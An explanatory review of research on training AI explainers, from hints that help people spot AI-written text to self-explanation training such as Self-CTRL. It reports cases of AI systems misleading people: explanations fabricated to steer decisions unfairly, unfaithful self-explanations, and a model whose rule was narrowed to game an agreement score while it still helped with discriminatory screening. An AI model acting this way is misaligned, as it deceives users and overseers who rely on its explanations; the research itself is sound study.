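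A higher logarithmic reward doesn't always mean more correct decisions. Suppose one style of hint gives people a 90% chance of being right on half the texts and a 30% chance on the rest, while another gives them a 58% chance on every text. The first leads to more correct decisions (60% on average), but the second earns a higher average reward (0.46 against 0.35). GRPO reduces this effect by putting the rewards for each text on a similar scale. Shu and colleagues say future work should compare their reward with one based directly on the predicted chance.

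### Testing the hints on new people

The researchers then compared HD-RL with three other ways of training the same model. The first replaced the volunteers' decisions with synthetic ones from Qwen simulating a participant. The second used a verifiable reward, where the model wrote hints followed by its own verdict and earned +1 if the verdict was right and −1 if it was wrong. The third used DPO on pairs of hint lists, with Qwen judging which list in each pair was better.

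They randomly assigned 693 people to hints from one of the four models and collected 7,455 decisions about 678 new texts. The estimates below adjust for text difficulty and differences in people's skill.

| Training signal | Overall accuracy | On human texts | On AI texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted decisions of people (HD-RL) | 63.7% | 66.6% | 60.7% |
| Predicted decisions of a model playing a person | 55.1% | 61.8% | 48.2% |
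| Correctness of the model's own verdict | 54.6% | 61.0% | 48.1% |
| A model's preferences between hints | 51.0% | 57.6% | 44.3% |

HD-RL did significantly better than each alternative. The 95% confidence interval for its overall accuracy was 60.4% to 66.8%, compared with 50.9% to 59.2% for synthetic decisions. Most of the advantage came from AI texts, on which people using the other hints did no better than chance.

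The verifiable reward made the model a good detector, and its verdicts were right 85.7% of the time. But the reward depended only on the verdict, so it did not encourage hints that would lead a person to the same conclusion. One AI-written text was a plea for help from a supposed student who had to build a computer processor. The hint from the model trained on verdicts was to look for "emotional vulnerability and personal stakes", which suggests a human author. The hint from the HD-RL model was to look for "carefully balanced disclaimers" and smoothly structured sentences.

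Training on a model's preferences had a similar problem. When Qwen judged lists of hints for AI-written texts, 83.6% of the lists it preferred pointed to signs of human writing. Training the explainer on these preferences with DPO made it write more hints of this kind.

### Why synthetic decisions did worse

When Qwen played a participant, 76.4% of its decisions were right, compared with 51.3% for the volunteers it was imitating. Shu and colleagues suggest that the model could already recognize AI text, so its decisions were a poor guide to which hints help people who can't.

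Suppose people have a 37% chance of being right about an AI text with a misleading hint and 65% with a good one. A reader who can already recognize the text might be right 90% of the time with the misleading hint and 92% with the good one. A simulator trained on this expert would reward the two hints almost equally, at 0.89 and 0.92. GRPO can still learn from such small differences because it divides by the spread of rewards in the group, but the differences may reflect what sways an expert rather than what helps a beginner.

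The simulator trained on Qwen's synthetic decisions predicted those decisions much better than the simulator trained on people's decisions predicted people's, because Qwen's answers were more consistent. Its better predictions therefore did not show that Qwen was unlike the people who would use the hints.

The experiment does not show what caused the difference. Qwen may also have used different features of the text, or given the hints more or less weight than people do. Testing a stand-in that was as accurate as the volunteers but made different mistakes would help separate these explanations. The result also comes from a single prompt, which told Qwen to decide using the text and the hints, without asking it to imitate an ordinary reader's mistakes.

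### What the hints may be doing

People may have made better decisions by following cues in the hints, without learning to recognize AI writing. HD-RL hints cannot say "an AI wrote this", but words such as "balanced" and "smooth" can imply it, just as "grammatical awkwardness" can imply a human author. The reward would encourage such cues, because a correct decision receives the same reward whether the person understood the text or picked up on the hint's wording.

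Showing people a plain verdict might have worked even better. The model trained on verdicts was right 85.7% of the time, so people who always followed it would have been right far more often than people who used HD-RL hints. Only the rule that hints must begin with "Look for" and leave out the verdict stopped the explainer from giving the answer. Shu and colleagues chose this format to keep people's attention on the text and leave the decision to them. Researchers could test whether the hints taught people anything by removing the hints after a while and checking whether people still did better on new texts.

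The experiment also had no group without hints, so we know that HD-RL hints were better than the alternatives but not how much better they were than no hints. The original volunteers' 51.3% can't serve as a baseline, because they also had hints, some of which may have misled them. On AI texts, people using hints trained on a model's preferences were right only 44.3% of the time, and they might have done better without hints.

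HD-RL learns from many people's decisions but doesn't adapt its hints to the individual reader. The simulator predicts how people answer on average, so an experienced editor and someone who has never used a chatbot would get hints from the same policy for the same text. The researchers also tested only one task, with short Reddit posts and AI texts from a single model. People might need different hints for student essays, or for texts by a model with another style.

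### Steering people towards a chosen decision

HD-RL uses the true answer as its target, but the same method would work with any other target. If a designer replaced the true label in the reward with "human" for every text, the explainer would learn to write hints that made AI texts look human. Other researchers have built systems that steer people towards a particular decision, whether or not it is correct.

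In *User Decision Guidance with Selective Explanation Presentation from Explainable-AI* (Fukuchi and Yamada, 2024), people traded stocks in a simulation with the help of an AI's price predictions. For each day, the system had three saliency maps and six sentences arguing for different predictions, and it could combine these in 512 ways. A model of the user predicted how many shares the person would buy or sell after seeing each combination. The system then showed the combination it expected to bring the person's order closest to the one the AI favoured. *Dynamic Explanation Emphasis in Human-XAI Interaction with Communication Robot* (2024) applies the same idea to a robot that chooses which points to emphasize with its voice and movements.

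When the price predictions were right 75% of the time, the selected explanations brought people's orders closer to the AI's, and people generally earned more than with either of two simpler ways of choosing explanations. When the predictions were right only a third of the time, the selected explanations brought people's orders no closer to the AI's, and people earned less than those who saw all nine explanations. The groups receiving the selected explanations were small (39 and 35 people), but we would expect these results from a reward for agreement, which can improve decisions only as far as the AI's own choices are good.

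Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, went further and made up the explanations. They recorded how 272 people responded to AI recommendations and to scores for how much each feature had contributed, and trained a small neural network on these records to predict people's decisions. Then they started with random scores and adjusted them until the network predicted the decision they wanted. The scores had to add up in favour of the AI's actual recommendation, but otherwise they had nothing to do with how the AI had reached it.

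In one test, the target was to predict that Black defendants would reoffend and white defendants would not. In two others, the targets favoured men in estimates of income and one political side in judgements of biased text. On all three tasks, people made significantly less fair decisions, by at least one measure, with the manipulated scores than with scores from standard explanation methods. The effect was weaker and only marginally significant on a fourth task, spotting toxic comments.

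Li and Yin then used the same technique to help people, by steering them towards the answer suggested by a method that combined the AI's prediction with people's independent judgements. This answer was usually more accurate than either alone. The manipulated scores significantly improved people's accuracy on three of the four tasks, even though they contained no true information about how the AI worked. With both the harmful and the helpful targets, people found the made-up explanations about as transparent, useful and trustworthy as the real ones.

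## Training an explainer against a model of the listener

HD-RL's simulator predicts whether people will decide correctly, but it doesn't represent how they interpret the hints. Psychologists and linguists have modeled this kind of interpretation as speakers and listeners reasoning about each other. Some researchers have used these models to describe what makes an explanation good, and one group has used them to train an explainer together with a model listener. In this work, the speaker is the explainer and the listener is the explainee.

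### Three friends

The best-known model of this reasoning is the *rational speech act* model. *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference* (Goodman and Frank, 2016) illustrates it with three faces. One has a hat and glasses, one has only glasses, and one has neither. The speaker knows which is her friend and can say either "my friend has a hat" or "my friend has glasses". When she says the second, people tend to pick the face with only glasses, although the sentence is also true of the face with both.

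The model reaches the same answer in three steps. Suppose each face is equally likely to be the friend.

1. A *literal listener* rules out the faces for which the sentence is false. After "glasses", the two faces with glasses have a probability of 1/2 each. After "hat", the face with both has a probability of 1.
2. A speaker chooses her words by imagining this literal listener. In the simplest version, she picks each sentence in proportion to the probability it would give the right face. If her friend has both, "hat" would give that face 1 and "glasses" would give it 1/2, so she says "hat" 2/3 of the time and "glasses" 1/3 of the time. If her friend has only glasses, she always says "glasses".
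3. A *pragmatic listener* hears "glasses" and reasons about the speaker. She would certainly have said it about the face with only glasses, but only 1/3 of the time about the face with both.

By Bayes' rule, the probability of the face with only glasses is then 1 / (1 + 1/3) = 3/4.

| Friend | Literal listener after "glasses" | Chance that the speaker says "glasses" | Pragmatic listener after "glasses" |
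|---|---|---|---|
| Hat and glasses | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Glasses only | 1/2 | 1 | 3/4 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In one experiment that Goodman and Frank review, people divided $100 among the possible meanings of a sentence, and the model closely matched their average bets. People did little better than chance in most games that needed more rounds of "she thinks that I think". Real speakers also say more than the model requires, such as "glasses and no hat", perhaps because they are unsure whether the listener will make the inference.

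### From describing to explaining

The model can cover explanations if the sentences are about causes. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard, 2025) gives an example in which Alice comes back from a work trip with a tan. Bob asks why, and she says she was in Rome. Bob knows she could have got the tan from a tanning salon, or from being in Rome while it was sunny there. Five combinations of Rome, sunshine and salon are consistent with the tan. Rome caused it in only two of them, and it was sunny in both.

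If the five combinations were equally likely beforehand, Alice's answer raises the probability of sunshine from 3/5 to 1 and lowers that of a salon visit from 4/5 to 1/2, though she mentioned neither. If Bob knew it had rained in Rome all week, the same answer would leave him as puzzled as before.

The online essay *Model explanations should be pragmatic, with RSA and RL* expresses the effect of an explanation as a formula:

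P(y | x, e) = [P(e | x, y) / P(e | x)] × P(y | x)

Here x is the case, y is a possible answer and e is the explanation. The fraction in brackets is the "explanatory multiplier", the factor by which the explanation multiplies the probability of the answer. The face with only glasses starts with a probability of 1/3, so "glasses" has a multiplier of 1.5 for the literal listener and 2.25 for the pragmatic one.

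This suggests that an explainer should say whatever most raises the listener's chance of reaching the right conclusion. How much an explanation can help depends on the listener, since nothing can raise that chance for someone who is already certain of the right answer. The rule also requires the explainer to have the right answer, because an explanation can just as easily raise the probability of a wrong one.

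### Correcting the asker's mental model

A "why?" question is evidence about the asker's mental model. *Cooperative Explanation as Rational Communication* (Chandra, Chen and colleagues, 2024) assumes that people mostly ask about events they did not expect. The explainer can work out which mistaken beliefs would have made the event surprising, then choose a statement that corrects them.

In their example, Alice is leading Bob through a small town to buy him a snack. She takes the shortest route she can, but four things may affect it: Main Street may be closed for a parade, a shop called West-Mart may be closed, the bank workers may be on strike, and Alice may need cash. Bob may or may not believe each one, so he has 16 possible mental models. Alice can confirm, deny or leave out each one, which gives her 81 possible answers, but the researchers allow only the true ones.

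Bob's earlier silence helps Alice choose what to explain. Suppose he says nothing when they walk east, away from West-Mart, and asks why only when they turn south. He may not know that West-Mart is closed, or he may wrongly think that Alice needs cash. Either mistake would make the turn south surprising, but only the first would also make the walk east surprising. If people ask about 80% of surprising events and 2% of others, Bob would have stayed silent on the way east 20% of the time with the first mistake and 98% of the time with the second. If the two mistakes were equally likely initially, the first now has a probability of 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.98), or about 17%, so Alice should tell him that she doesn't need cash.

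The model scores an answer by how far it would make events unsurprising to Bob:

V = E[p₀ + γp₁ + γ²p₂ + …]

Here p₀ is the probability that Bob's corrected mental model would give to the event he asked about, and p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities it would give to later events. E is an average over the mental models he might have, and γ is a discount factor, as in a Markov decision process. If γ is above 0, Alice may mention before they reach Main Street that it is closed. The model also subtracts a penalty for each statement and a further "social cost" for telling Bob things he already knows, which can seem condescending.

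The researchers asked 100 people which statements Alice should make in various situations, 15 in all. They then fitted the full model and several reduced versions to the answers:

| Version of the model | Fit to people's choices (r²) |
|---|---|
| Full model | 0.88 |
| Alice assumes Bob believes nothing unusual is happening | 0.86 |
| Alice ignores Bob's future confusion | 0.81 |
| No social cost | 0.51 |

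Inferring Bob's beliefs hardly improved the overall fit, although it explained people's choices in situations like the turn south. One reason may be that the full model starts from a strong expectation that Bob believes nothing unusual is happening. Avoiding redundant statements mattered much more. People judged what Alice should say, so the results don't show whether her answers would have cleared up Bob's confusion.

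Chandra and colleagues built a tool on the same principle for programmers puzzled by JavaScript. For example, adding two empty lists in JavaScript produces an empty piece of text, where most languages would give an error. The tool looks for a mistaken version of the language's rules that would have led the user to expect a different result, and its explanation corrects the mistake. The tool has to infer the misconception from a single question, so the inference probably matters more here than it did in the town.

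### What ordinary AI explanations assume

In *Pragmatic AI Explanations* (2022), Feng and Tan argue that existing explanation methods are like a speaker who imagines only a literal listener. LIME, for instance, scores each word or image region by how much it contributed to a prediction. Designers usually display the scores in fixed colours, such as blue for positive and red for negative, with darker shades for stronger effects. They assume that everyone can tell the colours apart and reads them in the same way, but people with some kinds of colour blindness don't.

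The listener's situation affects what an explanation should contain as well as how it should be presented. When an AI system turns down a loan application, the applicant usually wants to know what to change. "Increase your annual income by $5,000" might help one applicant but be out of reach for another, and no one can follow the advice "be two years younger." To choose a useful explanation, the system needs information about what the applicant can plausibly do, which it doesn't need to predict whether they will repay.

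Feng and Tan suggest two ways to get this knowledge. One is to show people different versions of an explanation, such as different colour schemes, and learn from their responses. The other is to collect explanations from people who write as if their reader thinks the author is an AI. Many training sets contain explanations that people wrote for other people, and readers may interpret the same words differently when they come from a machine.

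There is some evidence for this concern. *Must AI Spell It Out?* (Das, Demberg and Feit, 2026) cites an experiment in which people drew fewer inferences from an ambiguous message when they believed it came from ChatGPT, even though they rated ChatGPT's ability highly. The paper's own results are more encouraging. In its experiment, 114 people monitored four drones' readings for problems, after a briefing that warned of some of the problems to come. One assistant announced each problem in full, such as "drone 3, battery low". The other used a version of the rational speech act model to plan its alerts, and said just "battery low" when the briefing made it clear which drone it meant.

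After a shortened alert, people's first click was correct 92.7% of the time, compared with 29.0% for someone going by the words alone. They caught 85.8% of all problems with the planning assistant and 78.5% with the other assistant. The two assistants also differed in which problems they mentioned and when, so the shorter wording may account for only part of the gain. The researchers also used briefings to control what people knew beforehand, whereas most explainers have to guess what their listeners know. Even so, the study shows that people can fill in what a machine leaves out, under time pressure and with little practice.

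Feng and Tan acknowledge a more basic difficulty. The rational speech act model usually assumes that speaker and listener share an understanding of the words and the situation, but an AI system has only an approximation of what a person understands, and its error is hard to measure.

### Scoring explanations with a simulated listener

A rough model of the listener may be good enough to tell a helpful explanation from a poor one. *Effective Explanations Support Planning Under Uncertainty* (Zhou, Besch and colleagues, 2026) tested this with directions to a hidden treasure. Fifty people wrote directions for each of 24 maps, for a partner who could see only the area nearby. A language model translated each of the 1,200 messages into suggested moves and promising places to look, and a planning program tried to follow them. A message scored well if the program reached the treasure reliably, took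 a short path, and rarely needed a new translation.

The researchers then used these scores to pick a good, a medium and a bad message for each map, and gave them to 150 new people. Each step up in quality shortened people's paths by about 3.7 moves. Other people, who could see the whole map, also rated the higher-scoring messages as more helpful. But a simpler model of the listener, in which the language model chose each move directly, did not improve predictions of these ratings.

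This is good evidence that a simulated listener can sort human-written messages into broad levels of quality. Training an explainer is a harder test, because the explainer may learn to write messages that suit the simulated listener but would confuse a person.

### Training a speaker and a listener in turn

Teneggi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Explanations via Direct Preference Optimization*, train a speaker against a model listener and also update the listener. The speaker explains the predictions of a fixed image classifier. They first describe the method for chest X-rays, where the classifier looks for lung opacity, a cloudy area on the scan. A fuller account of the work adds a classifier for 200 species of bird and another for 300 kinds of object from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

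The speaker is a neural network that receives the classifier's internal representation of an image. It produces a list of short claims, each marked "yes" or "no", such as "yellow belly (yes)" or "brown upperparts (no)". The listener is another network, which sees only the list and guesses which label the classifier gave. Both start out random, and each round of training has four steps:

1. The speaker writes four lists of claims for each image.
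2. The system scores the four lists and ranks them, which gives six pairs of a better and a worse list.
3. DPO trains the speaker on these pairs, while keeping it fairly close to the speaker from the previous round.
4. The new speaker writes eight lists for each image. The listener learns from them by ordinary supervised learning, with the classifier's label as the correct answer.

These updates resemble the reasoning about the three friends. In step 3, the speaker learns to choose words that suit the current listener, and in step 4, the listener learns what this speaker tends to say about each label.

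The score has one part for truth and one for usefulness:

score = fidelity + 0.2 × (probability the listener gives to the classifier's label)

fidelity = (correct "yes" claims + 0.4 × correct "no" claims) / all claims in the list

The researchers check each claim against annotations of the image made by people or by other models. A correct "no" counts for less because it is easy to find, since only about 30 of the 312 possible claims about birds are true of a typical photograph. If it counted equally, the speaker could fill its lists with features that the bird lacks.

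Suppose the classifier has labelled a photograph "American goldfinch", and the speaker has written three lists of six claims. The probabilities are invented:

| List | Fidelity | Listener's probability for "goldfinch" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six true claims that fit many birds | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.02 |
| Six true claims, including black wings and a black forehead | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.18 |
| Five true claims and one false one | 0.83 | 0.98 | 1.03 |

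The second list scores highest because it is both true and distinctive. The third scores higher than the first, even though it contains a false claim. In a list of six, replacing a true "yes" claim with a false one lowers the score by 1/6, or about 0.17, while a more confident listener can raise it by up to 0.2. The replacement therefore increases the score if it raises the listener's probability by more than 83 percentage points. In the ImageNet lists, which have twelve claims, the threshold is 42 points.

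A false claim could have this effect if the listener had learned to associate it with goldfinches. Jointly trained models can develop small private codes like this. With the usefulness term, the speaker's claims about birds were about as accurate as without it, but its claims about chest X-rays were less accurate.

### Topics and lay language

Listeners may also differ in the kinds of claims they find useful, so the researchers simulated listeners who prefer certain groups of claims. For birds, one listener prefers claims about the head, colour and patterns, and has no use for claims about the bill, tail or overall shape. For X-rays, a simulated doctor prefers clinical findings, and a simulated patient prefers descriptions in everyday language.

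The further a list departs from the listener's preferred mix, the less confident the listener becomes. For example, a patient listener might be 88% sure of the classifier's label given a list in plain words, but only 73% sure given an equally informative list in clinical terms. The clinical list then gets a lower score and is more often the worse half of a pair. The speaker gets no description of the preferences and has to learn them from the pairs.

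The lists moved towards each listener's preferred mix, and the listeners still guessed about as well as before. However, this method produces a separate speaker for each kind of listener and, like HD-RL, doesn't adapt to the individual. Teneggi and colleagues leave for future work a single speaker that can adapt to several listeners.

### What the listeners could guess

To test the usefulness term, the researchers also trained a *literal speaker* that was scored only on fidelity. Each speaker had its own listener, trained on that speaker's lists.

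| Images | Possible labels | Claims per list | Listener accuracy, literal speaker | Listener accuracy, listener-aware speaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 200 | 6 | 13.5% | 52.8% |
| ImageNet objects | 300 | 12 | 33.7% | 67.1% |
| Chest X-rays | 2 | 4 | 84.6% | 98.7% |

Accuracy here means how often the listener's guess matches the classifier's label, whether or not that label is right. The X-ray classifier was correct only 78.2% of the time, so a listener matching its labels 98.7% of the time must reproduce many of its mistakes.

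The improvements are large, and they come from making the speaker informative as well as truthful. With lists of the same length, the listener-aware speaker was also more accurate than V-IP, an existing method that chooses each claim by how much it reveals about the label. V-IP's accuracy was 26.2% on birds and 51.1% on ImageNet, though V-IP was more accurate than the listener-aware speaker when the lists were longer.

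These figures don't show how well a person would do, because each listener had learned its own speaker's habits. The listener-aware speaker tended to make much the same claims about every bird with the same label. A listener can learn to recognize that set of claims as a whole, without knowing what a yellow belly looks like.

The researchers therefore asked 40 people to identify birds from the lists alone, choosing from five species. They hid the species' names and gave people a visual guide to the five birds. Participants had not trained with any of the speakers, so a private code would have been no use to them. Overall, they did best with the listener-aware speakers, especially the one trained for the listener who prefers head, colour and patterns. The results for two similar yellow birds show how much depended on the particular claims:

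| Species | Literal speaker | Listener-aware speaker | Listener-aware speaker with preferred topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| American goldfinch | 6% | 52% | 79% |
| Wilson's warbler | 44% | 60% | 36% |

The literal speaker's list for the goldfinch left out the bird's yellow color. The listener-aware speaker included it, but its claims also fitted the warbler. The speaker with preferred topics added the goldfinch's black wings and forehead. The same speaker had learned to avoid claims about the bill, which were the most useful ones for the warbler.

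The overall result looks better than it would for birds in general because the researchers picked the species on which the model listeners had done best, while balancing shared and distinctive features. On these five species, the listener for the ordinary listener-aware speaker was right 83% to 100% of the time, compared with 52.8% across all 200. The study shows that an explanation that works very well for a model listener can also help people, but it can't show how well people do when the model listener does poorly. Even for the goldfinch, where the model listener was right every time, people were right only about half the time with the same speaker.

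### True of the image

The "fidelity" in the score measures whether the claims are true of the image, not whether they reflect how the classifier works. Suppose a classifier recognizes goldfinches by the thistles they often perch on and ignores the bird. A speaker could still list the yellow belly, black wings and black forehead. Every claim would be true and the listener would guess "goldfinch", so the list would get nearly the highest possible score while giving a false impression of the classifier. Someone relying on the list would not expect the classifier to label a sparrow on a thistle as a goldfinch.

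Teneggi and colleagues give the speaker access to the classifier's internal representation, which limits what the speaker can say. If that representation contained nothing about colour, the speaker's claims about colour would be random and wouldn't help the listener. But a representation can contain information that the classifier doesn't use for its final label.

The researchers also found that the listener did better on labels where the classifier was more accurate. Across bird species, the classifier's accuracy accounted for 25% of the variation in the listener's accuracy with the listener-aware speaker, and only 2% with the literal one. They take this as a sign that the explanations convey something about the classifier. But it could also be that some birds look more distinctive, which would make them easier to classify and describe.

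The researchers suggest bringing the two properties together by redefining fidelity so that it depends on which features statistical tests show to be important to the classifier's predictions. In the goldfinch example, the speaker would then have a reason to mention the thistle, if its possible claims included one about thistles.

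## Training language models to explain their own behaviour

Showing the goldfinch classifier a sparrow on a thistle would show that any explanation that left out the thistles was incomplete. Researchers can test language models in the same way, by changing a question and checking whether the answer changes as the explanation implied. Language models can also write the explanations themselves, so the same model can be both the explainer and the model being explained. The explainee is usually another model, acting either as a simulator that predicts what the first model will do or as a judge of whether its explanation and behaviour agree.

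### Predicting the answer to a changed question

*Counterfactual simulatability* measures how well someone who has read a model's explanation of one answer can predict the model's answer to a changed input. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, measured this for explanations in ordinary language. In their main example, GPT-4 answered "yes" when asked whether it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca, explaining that Morocco is a mostly Muslim country where people don't often eat pork, and that a BLT contains bacon. A reader would expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it answered that it is not.

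The explanation was plausible but gave the reader a false picture of the model. On questions with two possible answers, predictions based on the explanations matched the models' answers about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The explanations people found most plausible were no more useful for predicting answers, so training a model on people's approval may not fix the problem.

An observer might also predict many answers correctly without any explanation. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, allow for this by having each predictor guess twice, first without the explanation and then with it. Their measure is the *normalized simulatability gain*:

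gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises the predictor's accuracy from 80% to 86%, the gain is 0.06 / 0.20 = 0.30, or 30% of the possible improvement. An explanation that misleads the predictor produces a negative gain.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models without training any of them to explain itself. In one task, a model judged from a short description whether a patient had heart disease. Five other models then predicted its judgement of a similar patient, who differed in one or two features such as age. Across all tasks, the explanations improved the predictions by 11% to 37% of the maximum possible, depending on the model. But between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to drive on into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that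 it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve into the men.

### Rewarding agreement

*Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to make a model's explanations and behaviour consistent with each other. The model gets two separate prompts. One is an ordinary request, and the model's response is the behaviour, y. The other asks how the model handles requests of that kind, and its answer is the explanation, e. The model writes each without seeing the other, so it can't fit the explanation to the response.

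A scoring function φ is high when the explanation predicts the behaviour. The loss, which training tries to reduce, is the average score with its sign reversed:

L = −E[φ(e, y)]

The model can reduce this loss in two ways. *Explanation training* makes explanations that fit the behaviour more likely. *Behaviour training* makes responses that fit the explanation more likely. A weight λ combines them:

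L = λ × L(behaviour) + (1 − λ) × L(explanation)

With λ at 0, training updates only the explanations, with λ at 1 only the behaviour, and with λ at 0.5 both equally.

Each update resembles GRPO:

1. The model writes a group of explanations and a group of responses.
2. The system scores every explanation against a single reference response, usually the one the model is most likely to give.
3. It scores every response against a single reference explanation, chosen in the same way.
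4. Training compares each score with its group's average and updates the model accordingly.

Using one reference takes less compute than scoring every pair, which would require 64 scores for eight explanations and eight responses. But an explanation gets no reward for predicting the model's less common responses.

### A model that flips coins

In the first experiment, Pres and colleagues trained a small Llama model to imitate 100 named coins, each with its own probability of landing heads. When asked, the model flips a coin by writing a string of Hs and Ts, or explains it by writing a short program that gives the probability of heads. The initial training data included flips for all 100 coins but the true probabilities for only 50. The researchers then used explanation training on 40 of the other 50 coins and kept the last ten for testing.

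The score is the average log-likelihood of the flips. If the model states a probability p and then flips h heads and t tails, the score is:

φ = [h ln p + t ln(1 − p)] / (h + t)

Suppose the model's flips for one coin are H H T H H H T H H T, which is seven heads and three tails, and that it has written four explanations:

| Stated probability of heads | Calculation | Score | Compared with the group's average |
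|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.7 ln 0.3 + 0.3 ln 0.7 | −0.95 | −0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.7 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.5 | −0.69 | +0.06 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.3 ln 0.3 | −0.61 | +0.14 |
| 0.9 | 0.7 ln 0.9 + 0.3 ln 0.1 | −0.76 | −0.01 |

Training makes the model more likely to state 0.7 and less likely to state 0.3. Stating the proportion of heads in the model's own flips always scores best, even if the coin it was imitating had a true probability of 0.8. The training therefore rewards the model for describing what it does, and needs no correct answers from outside. In the experiment, each run had 100 flips and the model wrote ten explanations per update.

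Pres and colleagues used R² to measure how well the stated probabilities matched the model's own flips. A value of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 means the model did no better than stating the average for every coin. On the ten held-out coins, R² rose from 0.24 to 0.64. It reached 0.65 on the 40 coins used in training, so the model seems to have learned something more general than 40 separate numbers. A version of the model that had seen the true probabilities for those 40 coins scored 0.62 on the held-out ones. With only ten coins, this small difference means little, but the training apparently worked about as well as supplying the answers.

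### Rules about refusing requests

The second experiment dealt with requests that a model might refuse. The explanation prompt called for a description, in two or three sentences, of how the model handles a category of request, such as requests that could elicit hate speech. The description had to include what the model would write, what it would not write, and under what conditions.

No formula can score such a rule, so the researchers used eight copies of the original model as judges. Four were each told to favour a school of ethics, and four were each told to reject one. Each judge estimated the probability that the response followed the rule, and φ was the average of these estimates. The researchers expected the judges to disagree about a vague rule such as "be safe", which would encourage more specific rules.

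Pres and colleagues tested the trained models with Gemini 2.5 Flash as an outside auditor. In one test, Gemini read a rule and wrote new requests that the model should refuse if the rule was accurate. In another, it predicted the model's responses to 400 borderline requests, with and without the rule. They also checked how often the model refused harmless requests from real users.

| | Before training | Explanation training | Both | Behaviour training |
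|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused when the auditor expected it to | 36% | 92% | 91% | 62% |
| Normalized simulatability gain | −0.09 | 0.81 | 0.66 | −0.29 |
| Refused harmless requests | 1% | 3% | 7% | 10% |

Explanation training made the rules far more useful to the auditor. Without a rule, the auditor predicted about 73% of the borderline cases correctly, both before and after training. The gains imply that reading the rule lowered the auditor's accuracy to about 71% before training and raised it to about 95% afterwards.

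Behaviour training mainly affected safety. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 15.0% to 0.5%. Training both sides lowered it to 3.5%. The training also led to more refusals of harmless requests, though general knowledge scores hardly changed.

### Changing the rule or changing the response

In one request from the experiment, a user asks the model to read university applicants' personal statements and flag minority candidates who might "struggle with the program's traditional values". Before training, the model's rule excluded content that promotes discrimination, but the model offered to help. None of the eight judges considered the offer consistent with the rule.

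After behaviour training, the model refused the request. After explanation training, it still complied, but its rule now excluded only such things as instructions for suicide, recipes for explosives and the exact locations of public figures' homes. All eight judges accepted both outcomes. The narrower rule predicts the model's behaviour better, and a developer who reads it might notice that it doesn't exclude discrimination. Anyone who takes a high agreement score as a sign of good conduct would be badly misled.

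The example also shows a weakness in the judging. The judges were told to answer "No" if a rule addressed a different topic from the request, yet all eight accepted a rule about suicide and explosives for a request about admissions. A rule that lists extreme harms is easy to satisfy and also makes the auditor's first test easier to pass. After explanation training, one such rule led the auditor to ask how to engineer a deadly virus, which most models would refuse. Part of the rise from 36% to 92% may therefore come from rules that describe only the clearest refusals. The gain on borderline requests is stronger evidence, although such a rule would also do well on those requests if the model helped with most of them.

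After behaviour training, the judges saw more agreement, but the rules became less useful to the auditor. Pres and colleagues suggest that the rules stayed vague while the model became more cautious in general. The auditor could then predict 78.5% of borderline cases without a rule, so there was less room for a rule to improve its predictions. On the first test, a simpler method that rewarded responses the model endorsed, without showing the judge any rule, did slightly better than behaviour training, so the explanations may have contributed little to the improvement in behaviour.

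The researchers used only explanation training on the coins, but the coins can also illustrate the risk. Suppose the model states a 0.9 probability of heads and behaviour training uses the same score. Nine heads and one tail would score −0.33, while ten heads would score −0.11. The model would therefore learn to write only heads and would no longer behave like a coin with a 0.9 probability of heads. If training updated both the explanation and the behaviour, the model could reach a perfect score by stating a probability of 1 and always writing heads.

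A model could also be consistent by claiming to refuse everything and then doing so. To prevent this, Pres and colleagues rewarded the model for engaging with requests that the rule allowed, and mixed in ordinary instruction training. Early versions also drifted towards giving "be safe" as the rule for every category. A second model, Qwen3-8B, complied with almost every request, so its responses rarely tested what a rule excluded. With this model, vague and specific rules scored about the same, and explanation training brought only limited gains.

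Training a model to explain its behaviour can also change that behaviour unintentionally, because the same network writes both the explanations and the responses. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) found that training a model on records of its own behaviour could improve narrow self-predictions but also changed the behaviour, so the model's self-descriptions were partly out of date. *Introspective Coupling* (Guo, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) reduced this problem by training models on explanations of their original behaviour while penalising drift away from it. Some drift remained, but where the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the models' explanations fitted the new behaviour in 63% to 82% of cases across three tasks. Without the penalty, the explanations fitted the old behaviour better. Pres and colleagues used a similar penalty during explanation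 training, so their results are less likely to describe an outdated model.

### Explaining oddities in real conversations

The coins and refusals are narrow subjects for a model to explain. In *Would This Change Your Answer?* (August 2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues studied whatever strange behaviour they could find, mostly in real conversations. In one case, a user asked Gemma-3-27B to explain code that included a function called randomNum. The function multiplies a random fraction by its first number, rounds down and adds its second, so randomNum(10, 2) returns a number from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9.

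An investigating model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, looked for the cause by editing the prompt and sampling new responses. The code called the two numbers "max" and "min". When the investigator renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30 responses, down from 26 of 30. The names had apparently suggested a range that the arithmetic did not produce.

Each investigation produced a written report of the behaviour's causes and the supporting experiments, along with a set of yes-or-no questions about whether particular edits would change the behaviour. The answer was "yes" if the edit had changed the frequency of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and "no" if it had changed it by at most 15. Karvonen and colleagues trained two Qwen models to reproduce these reports and answers by supervised learning, without a reward.

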